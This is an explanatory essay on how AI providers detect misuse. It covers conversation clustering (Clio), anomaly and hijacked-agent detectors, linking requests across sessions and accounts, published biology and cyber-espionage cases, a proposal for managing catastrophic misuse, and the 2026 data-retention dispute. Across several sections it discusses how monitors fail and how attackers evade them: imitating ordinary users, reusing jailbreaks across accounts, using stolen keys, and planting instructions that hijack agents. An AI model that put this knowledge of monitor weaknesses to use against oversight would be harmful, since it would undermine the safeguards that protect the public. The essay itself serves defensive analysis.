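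The experiment tests how models behave and does not directly test misuse by users. A model that helps someone plan an attack may process the request normally, in which case there is no internal anomaly to find. The method seems better suited to catching a model that has been tampered with or that behaves differently in some rare situation. Johnston and colleagues think it may already be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and tests.

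### Clustering conversations with Clio

An analyst who doesn't know what to look for can also group conversations and check whether any group looks suspicious. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early system that did this for AI traffic.

Clio works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, and a method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats.
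3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow tasks.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by, for instance, the share of requests that Claude refused.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider can afford to run it often.

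Clio's main strength is revealing misuse that looks harmless one conversation at a time. It found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Because Clio compares conversations by meaning, it also caught some abuse that a search for matching text would have missed.

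Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. After the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it examined a large sample of those conversations for harms it hadn't anticipated. It did the same for political conversations before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited.

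Clio can also help a provider find mistakes in its classifiers. The team had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where this rating and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. These disagreements can reveal what a written policy or a classifier's training examples left out, though the rating may share some of the classifiers' errors because it also comes from a language model.

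A more basic limitation, which Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, is that Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, and one person's questions about a pathogen would probably be grouped with those of hundreds of students.

The version Anthropic uses to study general usage also discards very small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of those protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep. The safety team's version keeps small groups, but an analyst still has to notice them among thousands of others.

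Later work uses language models for more of the grouping. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) deals with online promotion of illegal goods and services, where standard clustering of embeddings worked poorly. Instead, a language model described each item in its own words, and a second pass organised the descriptions into categories. This found two coherent categories missing from the original list. Anthropic's self-assessment method has also found misuse that the company's other monitors missed. So far, though, these methods too have mainly found large-scale activity.

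### Gaps in the research

No public dataset contains real traffic from people attempting catastrophic misuse, and publishing one would expose private conversations and dangerous information, so researchers build their own datasets. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 records of AI agent activity, covering both malicious users and hijacked agents. A language model wrote the agent's side and simulated the results of many of its tool calls. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that even datasets contrasting normal agent activity with anomalies of any kind are scarce.

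An anomaly detector can perform poorly once more real data are available to test it, as happened in internet routing. *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (2026) used language models to collect a much larger set of real routing incidents than researchers had before. An established anomaly detector correctly identified only 57.67% of the new events. No one has publicly tested detectors of AI misuse in this way, and there is little reason to expect them to do better.

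Normal use also changes with every major release, so a model of normal traffic goes out of date. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, conversations that used it were new by definition, and nearly all were presumably harmless. World events have a similar effect, as when news from the Middle East triggered Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured one form of this change. They trained detectors on records of agents using certain tools, then tested them on agents using other tools. When the detectors had seen fewer than about half of the tools in use, the one that looked best on familiar tools became the worse choice. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this.

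Detectors lost even more accuracy when the benchmark changed. Those trained on one set of agent records performed at chance level on another, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one of the designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on that second set. A general language model with written instructions, which had trained on neither set, reached 0.930. This suggests that a monitor that interprets an agent's actions handles new data better than one that has learned the statistics of a particular dataset.

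Few studies examine attackers who adapt to a detector by behaving like ordinary users. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that only one had tested adaptive attackers. This gap matters more for anomaly detection than for most other methods, because an attacker who resembles a normal user closely enough gets a low anomaly score by definition. To catch a patient attacker, a provider may have to rely on signs that are hard to imitate, such as the combined content of the attacker's conversations over several weeks.

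Results on agent traffic are also scarce, and most concern something other than misuse by the user. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors for hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or email. *MAADBench* (2026) covers teams of agents that make reasoning errors and pass them to each other. An agent that faithfully carries out a malicious user's plan is neither hijacked nor malfunctioning, so a detector could do very well on both tests and still miss it.

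The existing agent detectors have practical limits too. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that some need labelled examples or a template for each scenario, while others need access to the model's internals. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) is fast enough to check an agent's plans in real time, and on synthetic benchmarks it achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88 to 0.94. But Abbasi and colleagues point out that its tests on data from other sources included no harmless records, so those tests can't measure how often it raises false alarms.

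Finally, researchers have no agreed measure of success.

| Study | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Recall when the monitor flags 1% of familiar harmless conversations |
| Ganguly and colleagues | AUROC, and the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of harmful texts |
| Johnston and colleagues | AUROC |
| *Trajectory Guard* | F1 |
| Pramod and colleagues | Recall with a false-positive rate below 10%, and whether the first flag comes at the right time |

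These results can't be converted into one another without the underlying scores, so a reader can't tell which method is best. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, and none of the studies varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. This figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

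Pramod and colleagues argue that monitors should also be judged on timing, since a flag raised after an agent has sent stolen data to an attacker comes too late to stop the transfer. They give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal, which in one example is between messages 25 and 68. Their best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.95 at recognising harmful projects that users had divided into innocent-looking requests, but every monitor did poorly at flagging these projects at the right time.

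## Linking activity across sessions and acting on a flag

Each project in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues fits into one conversation. A real project may be spread over weeks of separate sessions or across many accounts, so a monitor that scores one exchange at a time may find only routine work.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

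Each task looked legitimate on its own, which kept the operation hidden for a time. Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the attack was sustained. Staff then spent ten days working out how far the operation reached. They banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

The overall pattern of use was much more revealing than any single request. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person could type. Claude also received much more data than it wrote, a sign that it was sorting through stolen material. But a company that uses Claude to process invoices could produce both patterns, and Anthropic presents them as findings of its investigation rather than as what first alerted it to the group. Anthropic detected the activity after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It has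 since improved its cyber classifiers and begun to prototype systems that would detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes more cases of this kind. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, and each price enquiry and supplier search seemed ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. No single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving people for money.

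### Reading more than one exchange

The simplest remedy is to give the monitor the whole conversation. Pramod and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the divided-up projects in their benchmark. The table shows results for one of their monitor models, with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful projects flagged | First flag at the right time |
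|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations picked out from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

More context clearly helps the monitor recognise a harmful project. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early flags are a problem if the monitor stops the agent, because they interrupt work that might turn out to be innocent. They matter less if they only send the conversation to a reviewer, who would presumably prefer an early warning to a late one.

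Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm occurred. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms. A provider looking for persistent attackers might disagree, since a refused request is evidence about the person who sent it.

To cover separate sessions, a provider can analyse a rolling window of stored traffic, such as the last 30 days of an account's activity. With a longer window, the provider is less likely to miss a slow project, but it must store more private conversations, and the window soon contains more text than a monitor can process at once.

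Summaries are one way around this. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a method in which a language model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic uses it to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be a test of the site or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks, and it may only be possible to tell which from the overall pattern. The team calls the method promising but early research. An obvious risk is that a summary omits an important detail.

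### What an account can reveal

Some evidence doesn't depend on what users write. Anthropic traced one suspicious account to internet addresses that a banned group of accounts had also used. A change in an account's behaviour can also be evidence. If a retailer's account has handled customer service for a year and suddenly starts probing other companies' networks, someone has probably stolen its API key, the credential that lets software use the model.

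Stolen keys have become common in serious cases. Anthropic reports that one politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief gets free computing, and the activity appears in the provider's records as the key owner's. Suspending the account therefore also cuts off an innocent customer, though that customer needs to replace the key anyway.

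An account does not reliably correspond to one person. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and carried the traffic of more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a group building software for military drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A monitor that scores accounts would have scored the reseller's customers as one user and could easily have cleared most of the drone group's accounts.

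### Linking accounts by what they are doing

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that links related requests regardless of who sent them. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then turns the request into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing groups of similar requests. The request joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. The system records the most suspicious requests in each group.

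A second language model then reads the new request alongside related ones from the group, but only if the request looks suspicious by itself or the group's requests together provide enough evidence. Suppose this review requires either a single request that scores at least 0.8 or a group whose five highest scores add up to more than 2.2. Five accounts each send a related request that scores 0.5. None reaches 0.8, but the fifth brings the group's total to 2.5, so the second model examines them together.

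Anthropic's Clio also groups conversations by meaning, but regrouping all earlier traffic whenever a request arrives would be far too slow for live use. Comparing each request only with the group centres is much faster. With this method, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

The team mixed simulated cyberattacks, each spread over many separate contexts, into harmless traffic. It counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

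| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking also helps at a higher catch rate. To catch 85% of attacks in the larger traffic, the new monitor refused 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor. Both figures are much too high for a commercial service, as is the 1.47% in the table.

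Real attacks are also far rarer than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. The harmful tasks were security exercises, so the results may not apply to biology, where a project could involve fewer and more varied requests.

Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings spent two months attacking it, and the team used their findings to improve it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently determined attacker can still hide the evidence. The testing also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up, because attackers reused variations of the same jailbreak under different accounts.

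### Five biology cases and the question of intent

By linking events, a provider can tell that several requests belong to one project, but it still has to judge what the project is for. Anthropic published five cases from 2026 in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

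In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. Such work can help in developing vaccines, and the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, and it found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude.

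In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the application was about weakening a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could be used to strengthen one.

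The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and both researchers said their aims were largely medical. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, but a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished work.

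Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Only some had notable dual-use potential, and Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Press coverage was sometimes more definite. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", though it also reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper it was "an incredibly nuanced situation".

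These cases suggest that a flag can show what someone asked for, and an investigation can often show where they work and whether they hid their location, but neither shows what they intended. Scientists in an unsupported country have to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless work, so doing so is less suspicious than it would normally be.

The user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even their honest answers would have misled an investigator.

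Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it didn't have to establish first whether the users intended to build a weapon. A regional violation is much easier to prove than that intention. The decision would have been harder if a scientist in a supported country had been doing the same research.

In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that AI companies are making value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement in these cases because it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and most of the agents. It had good reason to do so, since identifying scientists who may be innocent could endanger them.

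### Responding to a flag

**Blocking the answer** is the only response that prevents the model from helping, and the provider doesn't have to decide what kind of person is asking. A block can also start an investigation, as it did in the chikungunya case. But the attacker can see that the attempt failed and may take the request elsewhere. The platform in that case began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

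**Passing the request to a weaker model**, as Fable does, inconveniences honest users less than a refusal does, so a provider can do it on weaker suspicion. The bird flu case gives some idea of how well this limits harm. The classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas. That is probably fair given what they can do, but the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them and must have found them useful. The protection will also weaken as providers' least capable models improve.

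**Human review** adds context that a classifier lacks. A reviewer can notice that a civilian project will take place at a military institute, look up the researchers' publications or compare several accounts. But review is too slow to stop an answer in progress, and the biology cases show that experts may investigate and still not know what the user intended.

**Suspending the account** stops everything the user is doing on it, including requests that the classifiers would have missed. It is the harshest response for someone wrongly accused, so a provider should normally have a person confirm the evidence first. Suspended users may also return. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator was back within days. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, and Alibaba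 quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Deciding when to act on a suspicious account is also difficult. A provider that leaves the account open may learn who else is involved, but the attacker can keep using the model. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and continued investigating. It also shares its findings with other AI companies and the authorities where appropriate, which makes it harder for a banned user to switch providers.

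### Visible and hidden safeguards

All of these responses can be open or secret. In June 2026, Anthropic tried secrecy for requests about developing advanced language models, which is a different concern from catastrophic misuse. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected such a request, it still answered, but safeguards made the answer less useful and the user was not told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

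The practice drew strong criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought this "secret sabotage" supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised within about a day of the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for initially hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now considers this the wrong trade-off, so flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology,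 and business customers' software receives a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false positives. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely.

The argument about probing is sound and applies at least as strongly to weapons. But a secretly weakened answer is especially bad for an honest user who triggers it by mistake, because they may rely on it and have no reason to complain or ask someone else. The provider then hears about fewer of its mistakes, so a low reported false-positive rate is harder to trust.

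A provider can get much of the benefit of secrecy without corrupting anyone's answer. It can block or divert a request openly but not disclose what it does afterwards, such as reviewing the account's other activity. Claude's silent self-assessments already work roughly this way.

### Can a provider rely on catching persistent users?

If a project needs many requests, the provider gets many chances to catch the person behind it. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds on this idea to argue that a provider could keep bioterrorism risk low even if attackers can jailbreak each of its models individually. Greenblatt wrote it when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current models.

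Greenblatt would remove dangerous biology from the main model and offer it only through a separate service. Customers would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several different AI monitors would check the traffic, and experts would review the most suspicious requests. Anyone they caught attempting bioterrorism would permanently lose access and be referred to the FBI. The service could also pause access for a user with many requests awaiting review, so that they couldn't finish the project before anyone looked at those requests.

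Suppose the monitors flag 0.1% of harmless requests and catch only 5% of a skilled attacker's harmful ones. The chance of catching the attacker at least once in *n* requests is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 99.4% for 100 requests. The middle column of the table also gives this chance for shorter projects. The last column shows the chance if reviewers recognise only half of the flagged harmful requests, which lowers the effective catch rate to 2.5%.

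| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the user at 5% per request | Chance at 2.5% per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 92% |

For long projects, the result holds up fairly well even with mediocre reviewers. It depends much more on each request being an independent chance to catch the user. If one attacker in 20 always triggers the monitors and the other 19 have a method that never does, the average catch rate is still 5%, but 95% of attackers will finish, however many requests they need. Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan fails against an attacker who can consistently evade all the monitors. Greenblatt hopes this will be very hard when the monitors differ from one another and failed attempts lead to a ban.

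An attacker can also get around the plan by opening new accounts. At a 5% catch rate, they would trigger a correct flag about once every 20 requests, so they might lose five accounts over a 100-request project. If they can replace an account in a few days, as the chikungunya platform's operator did, these losses are only a nuisance. The argument therefore depends on Greenblatt's identity checks, which make accounts harder to replace and expose the attacker to arrest.

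Even then, a stolen account or a reseller can hide who is asking, and the threat of an FBI investigation does little to deter a scientist working for a foreign government. Linking accounts by their content, as Brown and colleagues do, would let the provider ban a whole group at once, but so far they have tested it only on simulated cyberattacks.

Many attackers would be a problem too. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected, at least one would probably succeed. Greenblatt suggests that if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapon construction are open at once, the provider should close the biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable.

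Redwood Research treats cybercrime separately because many people already hack for a living, and AI adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might only require letting no more than about 100,000 harmful requests through, so the provider can miss many more than it can for other kinds of misuse. This reasoning suits ordinary crime better than an attack on a power grid, where one working exploit might be enough. Greenblatt also expects that a provider may be unable to check the identity of everyone who uses its main model, which would make bans less effective.

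The plan offers little protection against a one-off request. Greenblatt concedes that it would be less effective if one to 30 very good answers were enough to make an attack much easier. Greenblatt doubts that so few would help much with bioterrorism, but calls this a possible crux. That doubt was more reasonable for GPT-4 than it is for models that can draft an entire research proposal in an hour. If a single answer could help an attacker that much, banning the user afterwards would be too late, and the provider would have to block the answer.

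## Who may store and read the monitored traffic

A provider can link activity over several weeks only if it keeps a record of what users wrote, and many organisations can't easily let an outside company do that. A bank's prompts may include details of an unannounced merger, a hospital's may include diagnoses, and a law firm's may include what a client said in confidence. In 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic and many of its business customers, and OpenAI soon offered those customers a different approach.

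Storing traffic was already normal. By default, OpenAI logs what business customers send through its API, the interface that lets their software use a model, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can instead get zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider can't compare it with earlier ones. The dispute was about whether these customers could keep this exemption for the most capable models.

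Despite its name, the exemption has always had gaps. At OpenAI, for example, it doesn't cover uploaded files or hosted agents, and their content is stored until someone deletes it.

### The case for each side

Some attacks can't be recognised without records of earlier conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in a later one.

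Records also help when misuse is discovered late. After Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign, it could work out which organisations the group had targeted and warn them. Without stored traffic, it could have watched only what the group did next. Earlier conversations may also help an innocent user by showing that an alarming request was part of legitimate work.

One objection to retention is that the patients and clients whose details appear in the prompts never agreed to it. Once a second company holds a copy, thieves can steal it, courts can demand it and employees can misuse it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026, after dozens of cases in which police had abused its data.

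According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that adds another trusted data vendor has to notify all its customers and update their contracts. The company also has internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects personal data rather than business secrets as such, and it permits storage that has a proper legal basis. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the law when it reports that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. In the United States, OpenAI lets healthcare customers who have signed a special agreement process patient information under some arrangements in which it retains the data. For many firms,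 the real obstacle is probably a promise to clients or a duty of professional confidentiality, which can be just as binding as a statute.

### The 2026 dispute

Anthropic ended the exemption for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, the day it launched Claude Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires customers to accept 30 days' storage of all prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, which include Fable, and for later models with similar capabilities. Customers could keep zero retention for other models and could switch on storage for only one part of their organisation. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's equivalent service, the stored data stayed with the cloud company.

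Under the policy, no Anthropic employee can read these records by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged conversations and anything the law requires it to keep.

Despite these limits, many regulated firms objected to the storage itself. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule. It still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

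OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, which is meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that customers had to let the provider keep sensitive content to use some recent models, though it doesn't name Anthropic. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over dissatisfied Anthropic customers.

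Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of a financial-sector security group worked on who holds the data and keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that such feedback comes from a self-selected group of large buyers and isn't a survey of the market.

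Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For those customers, it gave up the monitoring over time that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have reasoned that large, well-known companies posed little risk, but commercial pressure must have played a part.

Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule to organisations that haven't received notice that they qualify for the alternative, although CX Today's headline suggests the requirement has disappeared.

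OpenAI began rolling out its system to API customers on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* by Convective, an AI consultancy. In late November, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic's system had entered public beta, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come.

### How the two systems compare

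| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | The customer's own cloud storage | The customer's own storage under zero retention, or OpenAI's storage in another version |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer, though customer-managed keys appear to be optional under zero retention |
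| What the automated system reads | A rolling window of traffic | Stored exchanges that a classifier has flagged or a sampling rule has selected |
| What signal leaves | An alert to the customer, without prompts or answers | An alert to the customer, and its category and severity to OpenAI |
| Who reviews it | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to take action |
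| Who pays | Anthropic charges nothing, and the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer | The customer has to supply the storage under zero retention |

Both systems store conversations where the provider cannot access them, but rely on automated software from outside the customer's organisation to detect misuse. With Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs that software, and Pogorelec reports that all the data stays in the cloud company's environment.

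OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems seem to differ in how much they store. According to Convective, OpenAI's system encrypts only flagged or sampled exchanges and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer may not delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record, but no copy of its content. Anthropic's descriptions refer to the customer's inputs and outputs in general, which suggests a fuller record.

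Storing less traffic is better for privacy but could weaken detection. Suppose an attacker divides a project into 50 requests that each look harmless, so the classifier flags none of them, and the sampling rule selects 2% of exchanges (an invented figure). On average, only one of the 50 is stored. The chance that at least two are stored, which the system needs in order to compare them, is about 26%. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having the classifier flag exchanges on weak suspicion.

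A fuller record doesn't help if it covers too short a period. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic hasn't explained why the original rule required 30 days instead of, say, 20 or 60. Anthropic also hasn't said how long the new system's rolling window lasts.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models, as long as it notifies the customer in writing beforehand. It then stores the content in encrypted form on its own systems and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary for investigating or preventing "severe risk activity", it can also keep content that its classifiers flag and let its staff read it.

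This makes OpenAI's position closer to Anthropic's June rule than it first appeared. Anthropic imposed storage on everyone who used certain models, whereas OpenAI can impose it on particular customers. OpenAI's terms don't require it to suspect a customer before storing traffic that its staff can't read. Choosing customers individually could affect far fewer people than a general rule, but the written notice could warn a customer who is planning an attack.

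### Whether anyone can check the claims

Encrypting the stored data protects it from thieves and curious employees, but the monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it. Customers therefore have to trust that the software does only what the provider claims.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design is feasible and that verification is the hard part. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia also points out that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time.

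OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to one. A white paper lets experts look for mistakes in the design, but it can't prove that the company's servers run the system it describes. Customers who hold the storage and keys can check some things themselves, because their own logs should show when a program opened a record or used a key. The logs won't show what the program then did with the text, and people outside the customer's organisation can't see them.

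Hardware can provide better evidence. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that protects data even while a program is processing it. Someone with full administrative control of the server still can't see inside. Through remote attestation, the hardware can also produce a signed statement of which software is running there. If outside experts have examined that software, a customer can use the statement to confirm that the same version is running.

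Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team working on this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy, and that auditors can check them. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are especially difficult for misuse monitoring because a provider may need to retrain a classifier within hours of discovering a new jailbreak, and an independent examination of the new version could take much longer.

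OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. If they test Private Safety Processing and publish the results, people outside OpenAI will have much more evidence for judging it.

The accuracy of the monitoring needs checking as well as its privacy. Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false-positive rate for detection across sessions, so a customer can't tell how much storing the data improves safety.

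### When the customer investigates itself

Under both systems, the customer's own staff investigate an alert, and for some kinds of misuse they are the best people to do so. A bank's security team can find out within minutes whether a penetration test had permission, which no classifier can determine from the code. The team can ask an employee about a strange request, and it will usually know whether a stolen key or a badly configured agent caused the alert. Its members may also have clearance to read material that an AI company's employees are not allowed to see.

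Customers could still find it difficult to investigate alerts. Anthropic's system creates a "Safety Case" for each suspected threat. Pogorelec reports that it contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team has to find the conversation in its own storage. A large bank can do this easily, but a small biotechnology company might have nobody who can investigate, or the only person able to judge the biology might be the one who triggered the alert. Gogia said of OpenAI's system that zero retention moves the forensic work elsewhere but doesn't remove it.

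The problem is more serious when the customer is the misuser. If a company's managers are using a model for a weapons project and alerts go only to them, they learn that they have been detected. Even an honest company may prefer to dismiss an employee quietly rather than report an attempted attack that could embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits.

OpenAI's system offers some protection against this, because the company receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, and its announcement mentions no signal to the company. Anthropic's classifiers can still block individual requests. The company also decides which organisations are eligible, which should keep out most front companies but is a weak defence against a rogue department in a respected institution.

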